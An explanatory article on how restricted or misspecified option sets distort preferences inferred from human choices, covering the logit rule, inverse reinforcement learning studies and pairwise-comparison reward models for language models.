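# How restricted option sets distort preferences learned from human choices

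## How preferences are inferred from choices

Preference inference means estimating what people want from the choices they make. Economists use it to forecast how many commuters will switch to a new railway. Roboticists use it when a task is hard to write as a formula. A person demonstrates the task, and an algorithm infers the goal from the demonstration. Companies that build language models ask people which of two answers is better and train their models on those judgments.

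A choice reveals a preference only relative to the alternatives. Someone who takes the bus in a town without a railway has not turned down the train, but an analyst who wrongly lists the train as an option will count every bus ride as evidence against it. The option set, which economists and roboticists usually call the choice set, contains the alternatives a person could actually choose. Ben-Akiva and Bierlaire, in *Discrete Choice Methods and Their Applications to Short Term Travel Decisions*, hold that an analyst needs to know what a traveller did not choose as well as what the traveller chose. They start with every alternative in the setting and remove those a given person cannot use, such as driving for someone without a licence. Travellers may also be unaware of some routes open to them, which narrows the alternatives further. The consideration set contains the alternatives the person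 noticed and weighed, and economists try to estimate it from purchase data. An algorithm often has no data on either set, so it uses an assumed option set, which contains the alternatives it treats as available to the person.

### The logit rule

A reward function gives each outcome a number for how much a person wants it; economists call the number utility. People do not always take the option with the highest reward, and the same person facing the same options may choose differently on different days, so most methods predict probabilities. The usual formula is the logit model. For an option c in an option set S,

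P(c | S) = exp(βr(c)) / Σ exp(βr(c′)),

where r is the reward function and the sum runs over every option c′ in S, including c itself. Each option gets a positive weight that grows exponentially with its reward, and its probability is its share of the total weight.

The parameter β sets how closely choices follow reward. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) describes it as a coefficient for how rational the person is. If the rewards of two options differ by 1, the person picks the better one half the time at β = 0, about 73% of the time at β = 1, and more than 99% of the time at β = 5.

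In the formula for the probability of a choice, the numerator contains only the chosen option, and the rejected options enter through the sum in the denominator. A mistake about what those other options were changes that sum, so the same observed choice supports a different conclusion about reward.

The formula can also be derived from a psychological model. In 1927 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed that a person perceives each option with a random, normally distributed disturbance and picks whichever seems best at that moment. If the disturbances are independent and instead follow a Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve with a long right tail, the choice probabilities take exactly the logit form. McFadden (1976), in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, pointed out that one person whose tastes fluctuate is formally equivalent to a population whose tastes are fixed but differ from person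 to person. A low β can therefore reflect careless choosing, disagreement within the population, or unmeasured attributes of the options.

### One rule in three fields

McFadden introduced the logit model to economics to forecast travel. According to the online reference Econlib, he shared the 2000 Nobel Prize for his theory and methods for analysing discrete choice. Machine learning uses the same model in two places.

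One method is inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning trains a system to earn as much reward as it can. For example, when a person steers a robot across a room, the algorithm treats the path as a choice from all the paths the person might have taken. As Jeon and colleagues note, Bayesian versions of the method apply the logit rule unchanged. They start with a prior belief over reward functions and update it after each demonstration. Some older versions require only that the demonstrated path score at least as high as every other path, which is what the logit rule becomes as β grows without limit.

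The other is the training of language models on human comparisons, where the rule appears as the Bradley–Terry model. This is the logit model for two options. With only A and B in the set, the formula reduces to

P(A) = σ(β(r(A) − r(B))),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)) turns any number into a probability. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) names this model as the basis of the most common objective for reward models, the networks that learn to score an AI system's outputs.

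*RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual pipeline. A language model produces candidate responses to a prompt, typically two, and an annotator picks the better one. Developers then train a reward model on many of these choices. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), they usually build the reward model by replacing the part of a pretrained language model that predicts the next word with a layer that outputs a single number. Training minimizes the average of −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)), with β fixed at 1. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as logistic regression on differences in reward. Finally, reinforcement learning tunes the language model toward responses that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for drifting far from the starting model. Papers on language models often use β for the weight of that penalty,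 which is different from the β of the logit rule.

Jeon and colleagues describe these methods, and several others, in a single framework. They treat any piece of feedback as an approximately rational choice from a set of options. A grounding function translates each option into robot behaviour so that the algorithm can evaluate the option's reward. For example, switching the robot off translates into whatever the robot had done up to that moment, followed by standing still. In a comparison, the option set is explicit because the person sees both alternatives. In most other kinds of feedback it is implicit, and the algorithm's designer has to supply it.

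| What the person does | Option set | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Compares two robot trajectories | The two trajectories on display | Explicit |
| Demonstrates a task | Every trajectory the person could have demonstrated | Implicit |
| Pushes the robot's arm to correct it | Every push the person could have applied | Implicit |
| Switches the robot off | Switching it off, or doing nothing | Implicit |
| Gives an instruction in words | Every instruction the person could have given | Implicit |

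A single act reveals more when the option set is implicit, since the person has in effect searched a range of options too large to list. Jeon and colleagues also call implicit sets risky, because the algorithm never observes the set and may get it wrong. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial that connects language-model training to the economics of choice, raises the same problem for learning from demonstrations, where the model assumes complete information about the option set. Comparisons largely avoid this problem because the developer knows which two responses the annotator saw, although someone still had to decide which two to show.

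### Three options, two of them on offer

Suppose options A, B and C have rewards of 0, 1 and 2 for some person, and β is 1. Facing all three, the person would pick C about 67% of the time, B 24% and A 9%. Facing only A and B, the person would pick B about 73% of the time, because B has a weight of e, about 2.72, and A has a weight of 1.

A learner that assumes the correct option set takes the logarithm of the odds, 73 to 27, and recovers the correct reward gap of 1 between A and B. Its estimate of C's reward does not change, because that reward does not appear in the formula for a choice between A and B.

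If a learner wrongly counts C, the best option, as available, it treats the person as having declined C every time. Under the logit rule, lowering C's reward always improves the fit to these apparent refusals, so maximum-likelihood estimation drives that reward toward minus infinity.

The error grows quickly. Suppose a learner compares the true hypothesis that C is worth 2 with a false one that C is worth 0, and both give A and B their correct values. Each choice of A or B favours the false hypothesis by a factor of about 2.35. From even odds, ten choices put it ahead by more than 5,000 to one. A prior, or a penalty on extreme estimates, will keep C's estimated reward finite, but the estimate will still fall as data arrive. If this learner later chooses for the person with all three options available, it will pick B, giving the person a reward of 1 instead of the 2 available from C. The regret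 is the true reward lost by acting on a wrong inference instead of the right one, which here is 1.

The example treats A, B and C as unrelated items, but practical models usually describe options by their attributes. Choices among the options people had can then help predict how they would choose if other options were available. McFadden used this approach in the early 1970s to forecast demand for BART, the San Francisco Bay Area rail system, before it opened. The team surveyed travellers in 1972 and 1973 and modelled how their choices depended on attributes such as waiting time and the distance to a stop. The model predicted that BART would carry 6.3% of journeys to work, while the official forecast was about 15%. The actual share in 1975 was 6.2%.

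That forecast was a striking success for inference about an absent option, although McFadden conceded in *The Path to Discrete-Choice Models* (2002) that it was partly "right for the wrong reasons". The team overestimated how far people would walk to public transport, and predicted that buses would carry 14.9% of journeys when the true share was 12.2%. The method depends on the new option combining familiar attributes in a new way. If none of people's existing options has an attribute, or all of them have it to the same degree, their choices can't be used to estimate how much they value it. A reward model will still output a score for a response unlike any that annotators compared, but that score is an extrapolation.

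### What unlimited data would settle

Statisticians distinguish between having too little data to estimate a quantity and having a kind of data that could not determine it in any amount. A quantity is identified if unlimited data of the given kind would determine its value.

Some failures of identification are harmless. Adding 10 to the rewards of A, B and C leaves every choice probability the same, because the logit rule depends only on differences in reward. Doubling all the rewards and halving β also changes nothing observable. Ben-Akiva and Bierlaire describe the usual remedy of fixing a zero point and a scale by convention. Zeng and colleagues note that the best-fitting reward function becomes unique once the reward of one reference option is known. This holds only if the data link every other option to the reference, directly or through a chain of comparisons.

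*When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) considers people who compare whole trajectories, or sequences of actions. Unlimited comparisons determine the difference in total reward between any two trajectories, and therefore every total up to a constant, but not necessarily the reward for each step. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) analyses how ambiguous the reward function remains even with infinite data of various kinds, including demonstrations and comparisons. It also examines which ambiguities matter for the intended use of the learned reward function.

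If a person only ever chooses between A and B, a reward of 2 for C fits the data exactly as well as a reward of −50, but the decision whether to provide C depends on which is correct. The misinformed learner is worse off than the ignorant one because its false assumption leads it to treat the data as evidence about C's reward, and more data makes it more certain of the wrong answer.

### Adding a second bus

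The misinformed learner still recovers the correct gap between A and B, because the superfluous term for C is in the denominator of both probabilities and cancels when the learner takes their ratio. This follows from a general property of the logit model called independence of irrelevant alternatives, which means that the odds between two options do not depend on what else is on offer. In random utility models, people maximise reward plus a random disturbance. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) notes that the logit is the only such model with this property.

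If the independence of irrelevant alternatives held for real people, a learner could study preferences two options at a time and trust the result in any larger set. The economist Gérard Debreu raised the classic objection in 1960, and transport economists usually illustrate it with buses. A commuter finds driving and taking the bus equally attractive and does each half the time. The bus company then paints half its buses red and the other half blue. The logit model now has three equally attractive options, and Bierlaire calculates in *Nested logit* that the model gives the car a share of one third. But repainting the buses should not change how often the commuter drives, so the car should keep its share of one half and each colour of bus should get one quarter.

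The model goes wrong because it assumes that the unobserved factors affecting each option's appeal are independent. A commuter who dislikes the red bus today for reasons the analyst cannot see almost certainly dislikes the blue bus too.

Because a logit model treats near-identical options as separate alternatives, it can distort estimates of preferences as well as forecasts. Suppose commuters do not care about bus colour, and half of them drive, a quarter take a red bus and a quarter take a blue bus. The car is chosen twice as often as each bus, so a logit learner with β = 1 infers that its reward is higher by ln 2, or about 0.69. If all the buses were one colour, half the commuters would still drive, and the same learner would find no gap. The learner has the correct option set in both cases, and the commuters' tastes are the same.

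Bierlaire presents one fix, the nested logit model, which groups the two buses and adds a parameter for how similar they are. Depending on that parameter, the car's predicted share is between one third and one half. The analyst has to decide which options to group. This is easy for buses but much harder for text, where two answers can differ in every word and mean the same thing. Xu and colleagues argue that human preferences over text violate the assumption for this reason.

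Voting theorists use the same name for a different condition, that a third candidate cannot reverse a group's decision between two others. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) tests whether language-model training meets that condition.

### Where the option set goes wrong

Three faults can enter through the option set, and they call for different remedies.

The learner may be wrong about which options were available, as it was when it counted C among them. This is option-set misspecification, a mismatch between the assumed option set and the real one. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) studies it for robots and finds that the harm depends heavily on the kind of mismatch, and that some kinds do no harm on average. Better knowledge of what people could choose would correct the mismatch.

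A learner can also know exactly which options people had and still infer the wrong preferences because of how those options were selected. The two buses are one example. Another is option-set confounding, the bias that arises when the options people see depend on their preferences. A streaming service that recommends opera mainly to subscribers who already like it will record a high rate of opera choices, and a learner that treats those subscribers as typical will overestimate how much everyone else likes opera.

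The option a person wants may also be missing from the set. Suppose someone would prefer C but sees only A and B. A learner with a correct model and the correct option set will accurately infer that B is better than A, but the person still goes without C. C is then an unmet need, which is something a person wants, or would want on seeing it, that no offered option provides. An outside option ("none of these") would let the person show that they are dissatisfied with both A and B, but it would not reveal that C is what they were missing.

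## Inverse reinforcement learning with a wrong option set: proofs and simulations

A learner that knows the option set exactly can still fail to identify a person's reward function, because many reward functions explain the same behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, described all the reward functions under which a given policy is optimal. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state, or situation, a person or robot can be in. Their analysis assumes that the learner knows the states, the actions available in each one and where each action leads.

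*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) restates the result as a set of linear inequalities. In every state, the action the person took must earn at least as much as each alternative, counting later rewards. Many reward functions usually satisfy all the inequalities. One that always does gives every state a reward of zero, since someone indifferent to everything could behave in any way.

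### Watching the same person in several environments

Amin and Singh illustrate the problem with an agent that always takes the shortest path through a maze to a square x. The agent may value only x, or it may also get a smaller reward from a second square, y, and pass through y whenever a shortest path to x allows it. Both explanations fit everything the agent does in that maze, but an experimenter can tell them apart by moving the walls. In one new layout, the agent's route shows that y has a reward. In another, the agent settles for y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4, which shows roughly how the two rewards compare.

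Moving a wall changes which paths the agent can take, so the experimenter is learning about preferences by changing the option set. Amin and Singh prove that this can remove all ambiguity except the harmless choice of a zero point and a scale. Their proof assumes that the experimenter can make any action lead to any state. The experimenter first finds the best and worst states with a knockout tournament, in which the agent chooses between staying in one state and moving to another. In each remaining state, the agent then chooses between staying and a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best state otherwise. The value of α at which the agent switches determines that state's reward on a scale from worst to best. The experimenter can test all the states at once in one environment, so about twenty environments are enough for 100 states and an error of 0.01 on a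 scale from 0 to 1.

Real experimenters have less power, so Amin and Singh also simulated an experimenter who could only build walls on a 10-by-10 grid. One square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. After watching the agent in a single maze, even the best method they tried was off by more than 5 on at least one square. They then chose each new maze to rule out as many of the remaining reward functions as possible. After 25 mazes, the largest error averaged 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the better of two methods that picked mazes at random.

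Often nobody can choose the environments. In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) consider a robot that does a series of tasks for one person. The person's reward has an unknown part that stays the same across tasks, such as courtesy to other drivers, and a known part specific to each task, such as parking the car. Whenever the robot's plan falls short of the best plan by more than a tolerance ε, the person demonstrates what to do. Even if an adversary picks the tasks, the number of such mistakes grows no faster than d² log(d/ε), where d is the number of unknown reward values. No algorithm can guarantee fewer than about d log(1/ε) mistakes.

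A limit on mistakes does not guarantee that the robot learns what the person wants. If the same task keeps coming up, the robot can copy the first demonstration forever and never err, so its ignorance matters only when the options change. Amin and colleagues also prove that, as with McFadden's travel forecasts, the value a person places on an attribute cannot be inferred from behaviour if every course of action yields the same amount of it. When the options differ only slightly, the guaranteed accuracy of the estimate is proportionally worse.

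### Unwilling or unable

All these results assume that the learner has the correct set of possible actions. Without it, the learner can infer that a person dislikes an action they were unable to take. Under the logit rule, an option with an extremely low reward has a probability close to zero and adds almost nothing to the denominator, which makes it nearly indistinguishable from an option that does not exist. If someone never takes a certain route, a locked gate explains their behaviour in that environment as well as a strong aversion does.

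Constraint inference tries to separate preferences from constraints by holding the reward function fixed. In *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Scobee and Sastry (2019) assume that the reward function is known and start with a model of the environment that is missing some constraints. They then look for the constraints that best explain why people's paths differ from the model's predictions.

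Suppose an unconstrained walker would cross a certain patch of floor on half of all trips. Forbidding the patch removes half of the total weight in the logit rule's denominator, so every observed trip that avoids it becomes twice as probable. Ten such trips are together about 1,000 times more probable with the constraint than without it. The algorithm adds whichever constraint removes the most probability without ruling out any observed path, then repeats. Without a stopping rule it would forbid everything that nobody happened to do, so it stops when another constraint would barely improve the fit.

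Scobee and Sastry tested the method on 16 volunteers who walked around an obstacle. They first estimated a reward function from people crossing the same space when it was empty. The algorithm then correctly inferred that there was an obstacle in the middle of the floor, although it missed some of the blocked squares and marked three free ones as blocked. In a simulated grid, it failed to detect a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. The simulated agents were travelling from the bottom left corner to the bottom right and would hardly ever have made that move even if it were allowed, so their paths gave little evidence of the ban.

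The data from the empty room allow the method to tell inability from dislike. Because the researchers already knew how people trade off distance, they could attribute the new detours to the obstacle. If the volunteers had come to dislike the middle of the floor, the algorithm would have reported an obstacle there too. The algorithm also treats legal and physical limits alike. In Scobee and Sastry's example, a car never exceeds 100 km/h because of a speed limit and never accelerates faster than 4 m/s² because of its engine. The difference matters greatly for inferring preferences, because a driver who could break the speed limit but doesn't has revealed something about their values.

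*Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) builds on Scobee and Sastry's formulation. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) ranks methods of this type among the most studied for environments without randomness. Its derivation of Scobee and Sastry's method also assumes that the rewards are known.

### Five kinds of mismatch

In most inverse reinforcement learning, the designer fixes the option set and the algorithm estimates the reward function, so any error in the set distorts the estimated reward. Rachel Freedman, Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan studied these distortions in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*.

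They begin with a shopper buying peanuts. The shop stocks an expensive pack with flashy packaging and a cheap, dull one with more peanuts. The shopper notices only the flashy pack and buys it. A robot that assumes the shopper weighed both packs infers a taste for flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. The purchase contains no information about these tastes, because the shopper's consideration set held only one item, which the shopper would have bought under any reward function. Each further purchase makes the robot more certain of its mistaken inference, as happened to the learner that wrongly counted option C as available.

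Freedman and colleagues sort mismatches by two properties. The first is whether the robot's assumed option set is smaller than the real one, larger, or partly overlapping, with each set containing something the other lacks. The second is whether the person had access to the best option in the two sets combined. In the A classes the person had that option, and in the B classes only the robot's assumed set contains it. There is no B1 because an assumed set that lies wholly inside the real one cannot contain an option the person lacked. They also leave out cases where the person picks something outside the robot's assumed set, since the robot could then detect the error and switch to a safe policy.

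| Class | Robot's assumed set | Best option | Mean regret | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Smaller than the real set | In both sets | 0.04 | 0.49 |
| A2 | Larger than the real set | In both sets | −0.04 | 0.49 |
| A3 | Overlaps with the real set | In both sets | −0.001 | 0.60 |
| B2 | Larger than the real set | Only in the assumed set | 0.228 | 0.64 |
| B3 | Overlaps with the real set | Only in the assumed set | 2.059 | 6.38 |

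The figures come from simulations in four 20-by-20 grids. A robot starts in the upper left corner, and an episode ends when it reaches the goal in the lower right or has taken 35 steps. Some squares contain lava. The reward function has weights for lava, for each step taken and for reaching the goal. The robot knows that the goal is worth 2 and has to infer the other two weights from a demonstration. For each grid, the researchers gathered every path that would be optimal under at least one candidate reward function. From this pool they drew six random pairs of real and assumed option sets for each class, for a total of 24 runs per class.

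In every run, a simulated person demonstrates the best path in their real set. The robot interprets the demonstration twice, once with the real set and once with the assumed set, and plans a route from each interpretation. Regret is the true reward of the real-set route minus that of the assumed-set route. It can be negative because a single demonstration leaves the robot uncertain even with the correct set, and a wrong set sometimes happens to move its estimate closer to the truth.

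Median regret was zero in all five classes, so the wrong set often made no difference to the robot's route. The averages depend on a minority of bad runs, especially in B3, where the worst run, with a regret of 24.7, accounts for about half of the average. The simulations show that B3 can cause very high regret, but they give only a rough estimate of the average.

The same team also built a fifth grid around a more realistic bias. People tend to take "goal" to mean "the place to finish", so the simulated person considered only paths that end at the goal. The robot assumed that the person could also choose one other path, which avoids the lava altogether and never reaches the goal. When the person demonstrated a long route through some lava, the robot inferred that they had rejected the lava-free path. This one extra path led to a regret of 0.666, almost three times the average for B2, the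 class to which this mismatch belongs.

### Learning the opposite of the truth

A small example shows how B3 can reverse an inference. Suppose a person dislikes both lava and long walks and can take only two paths, P with a reward of −3 and Q with a reward of −4. They choose P. The robot's assumed set contains P but not Q. It also contains M and N, two shorter paths with less lava and rewards of −2 and −1, which the person could not take.

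The robot compares the true rewards with the opposite hypothesis, in which every reward changes sign and the person enjoys lava and long walks. With β = 1, the calculation is as follows.

1. If the truth holds, P is the worst of the three paths in the assumed set. The logit rule gives it a probability of 9%.
2. If the opposite holds, P is the best of the three, with a probability of 67%.
3. The person chose P, so the evidence favours the opposite hypothesis by 7.4 to one.
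4. A second identical demonstration raises the odds to about 55 to one.

With the correct set, P and Q, the same choice would have favoured the truth by 2.7 to one.

If the robot's set had contained Q as well as P, M and N, the mismatch would belong to B2. The odds would still favour the opposite hypothesis, but by 2.7 to one. Rejecting Q is evidence that the person dislikes lava and long walks, and the robot can use that evidence only if Q is in its set. The person's choice can be the worst option in the robot's set only in B3. In B2 the robot's set contains everything the person turned down, so it always includes something worse than the choice, as long as the person had at least two options. In the A classes the person takes the best option of all, which cannot be the worst in a set of several.

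Freedman and colleagues found the same pattern in their grids. Their simulated person had two poor paths and chose the one with slightly less lava. With a B2 set, the robot correctly inferred that the person disliked lava, but it wrongly concluded that they liked long walks, because the set included shorter paths with just as much lava. With a B3 set, where the chosen path was the longest and had the most lava, the robot wrongly concluded that the person liked both lava and long walks.

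### When errors cancel out

The mean regrets for A1 and A2, 0.04 and −0.04, are mirror images, and Freedman and colleagues prove a theorem that explains why. Let V(X, c) be the true reward the robot earns if it interprets the choice c as a choice from the set X. If the real set is X and the robot assumes Y, then

regret = V(X, c) − V(Y, c).

Now swap the sets, so that the real set is Y and the robot assumes X. If the person still chooses c, then

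regret = V(Y, c) − V(X, c),

which is the first regret with its sign reversed. If the two situations are equally likely, their average is zero. When every pair of sets is as likely as its mirror image, all the regrets cancel and the expected regret is zero. Swapping the sets in an A1 pair produces an A2 pair, so a mismatch that does harm in one class has a counterpart that helps in the other.

The proof needs two strong conditions. First, the person must choose the same thing from every option set that might arise. This holds when the best option is always available to the person, which excludes both B classes and every unmet need. Second, overestimating the person's options must be exactly as likely as underestimating them. Designers tend to overestimate, because standard methods assume that a person could have demonstrated any path the robot can physically follow.

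Even where both conditions hold, regret is zero only on average. The standard deviation of regret in A1 and A2 was about twelve times the size of the mean. A company with a million robots might see the gains and losses balance, but a person with one robot could get a result far from the average.

Freedman and colleagues tentatively conclude from these results that designers should assume a large option set. A larger set makes A2, where misspecification helped slightly on average, more likely and B3 less likely. The B3 part of the argument is much stronger, because the A2 average of −0.04, over 24 runs with a standard deviation of 0.49, is too close to zero to count as a benefit.

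### The case for assuming less

*I Know What You Meant* (Jonnavittula and Losey, 2020) makes the opposite recommendation. The paper studies robot arms for people with physical disabilities. Someone steering such an arm with a joystick wants to teach it to carry a cup of coffee upright, but the controls are so difficult that their best attempt spills three quarters of the coffee. A robot that assumes the person could have demonstrated any movement, including a perfectly steady one, concludes that they wanted to spill it.

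In their proofs, Jonnavittula and Losey assume that the person always gives the best demonstration they can, which corresponds to an infinite β. The robot therefore rules out every reward function under which another demonstration in the assumed set would have been better. If that set is too large, the robot can rule out the true reward function and become certain of a false one. The robot never rules out the true reward function if the set is too small. In the extreme case, the set contains only the demonstration the person gave, which is compatible with every reward function, so the robot learns nothing. Jonnavittula and Losey argue that this is a better worst case than becoming certain of a false reward function.

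People who are trying to teach a task well rarely demonstrate their worst efforts, so a robot may see many demonstrations without learning the person's limits. Jonnavittula and Losey calculate that if β is 5 and a person can either tilt the cup or turn it over completely, the robot has at most a 29% chance of seeing the cup turned over in 50 demonstrations.

Their algorithm therefore builds an assumed option set around what the person did. It takes each demonstration and generates variants that the person could almost certainly have produced: one with small random errors, one that needs fewer joystick commands and one that holds each command steady for longer. Most of these variants spill more coffee than the original, so by comparison the person's clumsy attempt looks like an effort to keep the cup upright.

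Ten students tested the method by using a two-axis joystick to teach a real robot arm with seven joints. They taught it three tasks that the controls prevented them from demonstrating properly, and gave three to five demonstrations of each. The method estimated the intended reward more accurately and produced lower regret than a standard one that assumes people can demonstrate anything. It also outperformed a version that generated only the variants with random errors. The students rated it higher than both.

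This success depends on which options the set contains as well as on how many. The algorithm compares the demonstration with easier and mostly worse alternatives, so it interprets a flawed demonstration as an attempt to do the task well. That interpretation can be wrong. A user who tilts the cup on purpose, to pour half the coffee into a second cup, would also keep it more upright than the generated variants do, and the robot could conclude that the pouring was an accident. The study did not test for this mistake, because in all three tasks the controls kept people from doing what they intended.

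### Why the two groups disagree

Much of the disagreement arises because the two groups considered different cases. When Jonnavittula and Losey underestimate the option set, the person could do everything in the assumed set, which is class A1. When they overestimate it, the case is A2 if the person could reach the best option and B2 if they could not. They don't consider B3, which gives Freedman and colleagues their best reason for assuming a large set.

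The averages from the grids allow a rough comparison on equal terms. Underestimating costs 0.04. Overestimating costs −0.04 if the person had access to the best option and 0.228 if they did not. If p is the probability that they did not, the two policies break even when

−0.04(1 − p) + 0.228p = 0.04,

which gives p ≈ 0.30. On these numbers, a large assumed set is better on average as long as people can reach the best option more than about 70% of the time. That may well be true of an able-bodied person demonstrating a simple task, but it is unlikely for someone whose joystick cannot produce the right movement. The averages are too noisy for the 30% threshold to be precise. They do suggest that each recommendation suits the people its proponents had in mind.

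Freedman and colleagues judge success by average regret, whereas Jonnavittula and Losey's proofs concern the worst case. A robot that learns nothing from its user is safe in the sense that it never becomes certain of something false, but it may still act badly because it relies only on its prior belief.

The two papers report opposite results about confidence. In the grids, robots whose assumed set was too small became overconfident on average and those whose set was too large became underconfident, at least when the person had the best option. Jonnavittula and Losey prove the reverse, partly because they assume that people never make mistakes. Suppose a person chooses X over Y, and the robot compares the true reward function, under which X is worth 1 more than Y, with a rival under which X is worth 1 less. With β = 1 and equal priors, the robot gives the true function a probability of 73%.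 Now suppose there is also an option Z that is almost as good as X under the true function and terrible under the rival. Under the true function, the person might easily have chosen Z, so X becomes a less probable choice and the robot's confidence in that function falls to about 61%. A person who never errs would still choose X, so in Jonnavittula and Losey's proof the extra option can never reduce the robot's confidence.

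That cannot be the whole explanation, because Jonnavittula and Losey also simulated people who make mistakes, and robots that overestimated those people were still overconfident. What the option sets contain probably matters too. Freedman and colleagues drew both sets at random from one pool of paths, while Jonnavittula and Losey gave their simulated people handicaps, such as a narrow field of view or control of only one of three cars.

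A designer who shrinks the assumed option set can still end up in B3 by leaving in an option the person could not reach and dropping one they rejected, as in the P and Q example. Both papers support keeping every option the person is known to have turned down, and being wary of including better options without evidence that the person could have taken them.

### How much error the theory tolerates

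The option set is one of many things a learner can get wrong about people. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) ask more generally how far real behaviour can depart from a learner's model before the learner infers a misleading reward function. They assume unlimited data and judge the inferred reward function by two standards. The weaker requires it to have the same optimal policies as the true reward function, and the stronger requires it to rank all policies in the same order.

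A learner that assumes people always act optimally tolerates no error in that assumption, even by the weaker standard of recovering the right optimal policies. A learner that uses the logit rule meets this standard whenever people take the best action in each state more often than any other, whatever the exact probabilities. It ranks all policies correctly only if people follow the logit rule exactly, although its value of β may be wrong.

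Suppose a person overlooks some available actions, but the learner assumes they noticed everything. A logit learner with enough data will still meet the weaker standard, finding the right optimal policies, if the person always notices the best action and takes it most often. This is not guaranteed if the person overlooks the best action in some state. The theorem requires every action to have some chance of being taken, and an unnoticed action has none, but Skalse and Abate expect most sensible algorithms to treat such an action as merely rare. Freedman and colleagues' A and B classes also differ in whether the person had access to the best option. Class A mismatches can still do harm in their grids because the robot sees only one demonstration.

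Skalse and Abate prove that none of the standard models is robust to an error in the transition function, the rule that maps each state and action to what happens next. A learner with the wrong transition function cannot be sure of inferring the right optimal policies. Because the transition function determines which paths exist, a mistake about it is often also a mistake about the option set. A robot that models a locked door as unlocked will count the rooms behind it among the places a person chose not to visit. The models are also not robust to an error in the discount rate, which sets how much less a person values later rewards than immediate ones. Skalse and Abate found this surprising, because researchers usually pick the discount rate somewhat arbitrarily.

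Even with a correct model, the learned reward function may not work in a new environment, because reward functions that agree on the best policy in one environment may disagree once actions lead to different places. Amin and Singh removed this ambiguity by moving walls in the environment.

These theorems treat two reward functions as either equivalent or different. A transition function that is wrong by 1% therefore fails the test just as one that is wrong by 50% does, although the smaller error may do little damage. Skalse and Abate studied the size of such errors in a 2024 conference paper on how sensitive inverse reinforcement learning is to misspecification. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) covers both that problem and the question of what behaviour can reveal about a reward function.

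### From gridworlds to people

In a gridworld, the researcher writes the true reward function and both option sets, and can therefore measure regret exactly, which nobody can do for a real shopper. This control makes small simulations good for showing what can happen. A single grid in which a robot infers the opposite of the truth shows that a slightly wrong option set can lead to badly wrong preferences. The arithmetic behind this reversal isn't specific to gridworlds, since it requires only the logit rule and an option set that omits what the person rejected.

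The sizes of the effects, such as the regret of 24.7, depend on how much lava the designers put in the grid and how heavily they penalised it. Freedman and colleagues acknowledge that random option sets are unrealistic, and they planned to replace them with sets based on known human biases. They also proposed that robots look for choices that make little sense given the assumed option set, and then ask the person which options they really had.

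The experiments with volunteers record real human behaviour, but the researchers still controlled the limits on participants' options. Scobee and Sastry knew where the obstacle was. Jonnavittula and Losey set the tasks and made the controls difficult, and their participants were students with an average age of 22, not the disabled users for whom they designed the method. Neither experiment measures how often people in ordinary life lack the best option or fail to notice it, and gridworld simulations can't measure this either. Whether to assume a large or a small option set depends on that frequency.

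## Pairwise comparisons: how the pool of responses shapes the reward model

With pairwise comparisons, the learner doesn't have to guess the option set, but someone still has to choose which responses to compare. Annotators compare two responses at a time from a pool of responses to the same prompt, and the make-up of that pool can change which response the reward model ranks first. Whether it does depends mostly on whether the annotators want the same things.

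### When everyone shares one reward

Suppose all annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model with the same reward function and β = 1. The log odds that they pick A over B then equal r(A) − r(B), so unlimited comparisons of A and B reveal that difference exactly. If annotators also compare B with C, the learner can add the two differences to get r(A) − r(C), even if nobody compared A with C.

The learner therefore needs only a chain of comparisons from each response to every other. If each response is a point and each compared pair is a line, these chains make the graph connected. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, proves that some set of rewards exactly fits the win rates on a connected graph if and only if the log-odds sum to zero around every closed loop. That set is unique up to a constant added to every reward. Win rates produced by a shared reward always meet this condition,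 because the reward gaps from A to B, B to C and C back to A cancel.

When all annotators share the same reward, the make-up of the pool does not affect the estimated gap between A and B. A developer could add a fourth response, or fifty paraphrases of B, without changing it. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) treats this as the case of a single annotator, where the standard fit converges to the true rewards as the number of comparisons of each pair grows.

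Some responses may not be connected by any chain of comparisons. If annotators compare A only with B, and C only with D, the data determine the gap within each pair but not whether A is better than C. Data for language models consist largely of such disconnected groups. Annotators compare answers to the same prompt, and Procaccia and colleagues note that a language model often generates a new pair for each comparison, so a given response may appear only once. The reward model links the groups by giving similar scores to similar texts.

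Responses that nobody compared also get their scores by extrapolation alone. Some developers skip the reward model and use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model directly on the comparisons. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026), points out that good responses missing from a fixed dataset then produce no training signal. A method that samples new responses during training can find them, but if it uses a reward model trained on the old pool, their scores are still extrapolations.

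### When annotators disagree

Annotators often want different things, and the reward model's input usually doesn't identify who made each comparison. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the choices but is missing from the model's input, including the annotator's identity, mood and interpretation of the instructions.

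They prove that a reward model fitted to such data ranks responses by their Borda scores. A response's Borda score is the average probability that it beats another response from the pool. Ranking by this score is equivalent to a voting rule promoted by Jean-Charles de Borda. The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons of pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a learner that can give each response any score, with a small penalty on extreme scores.

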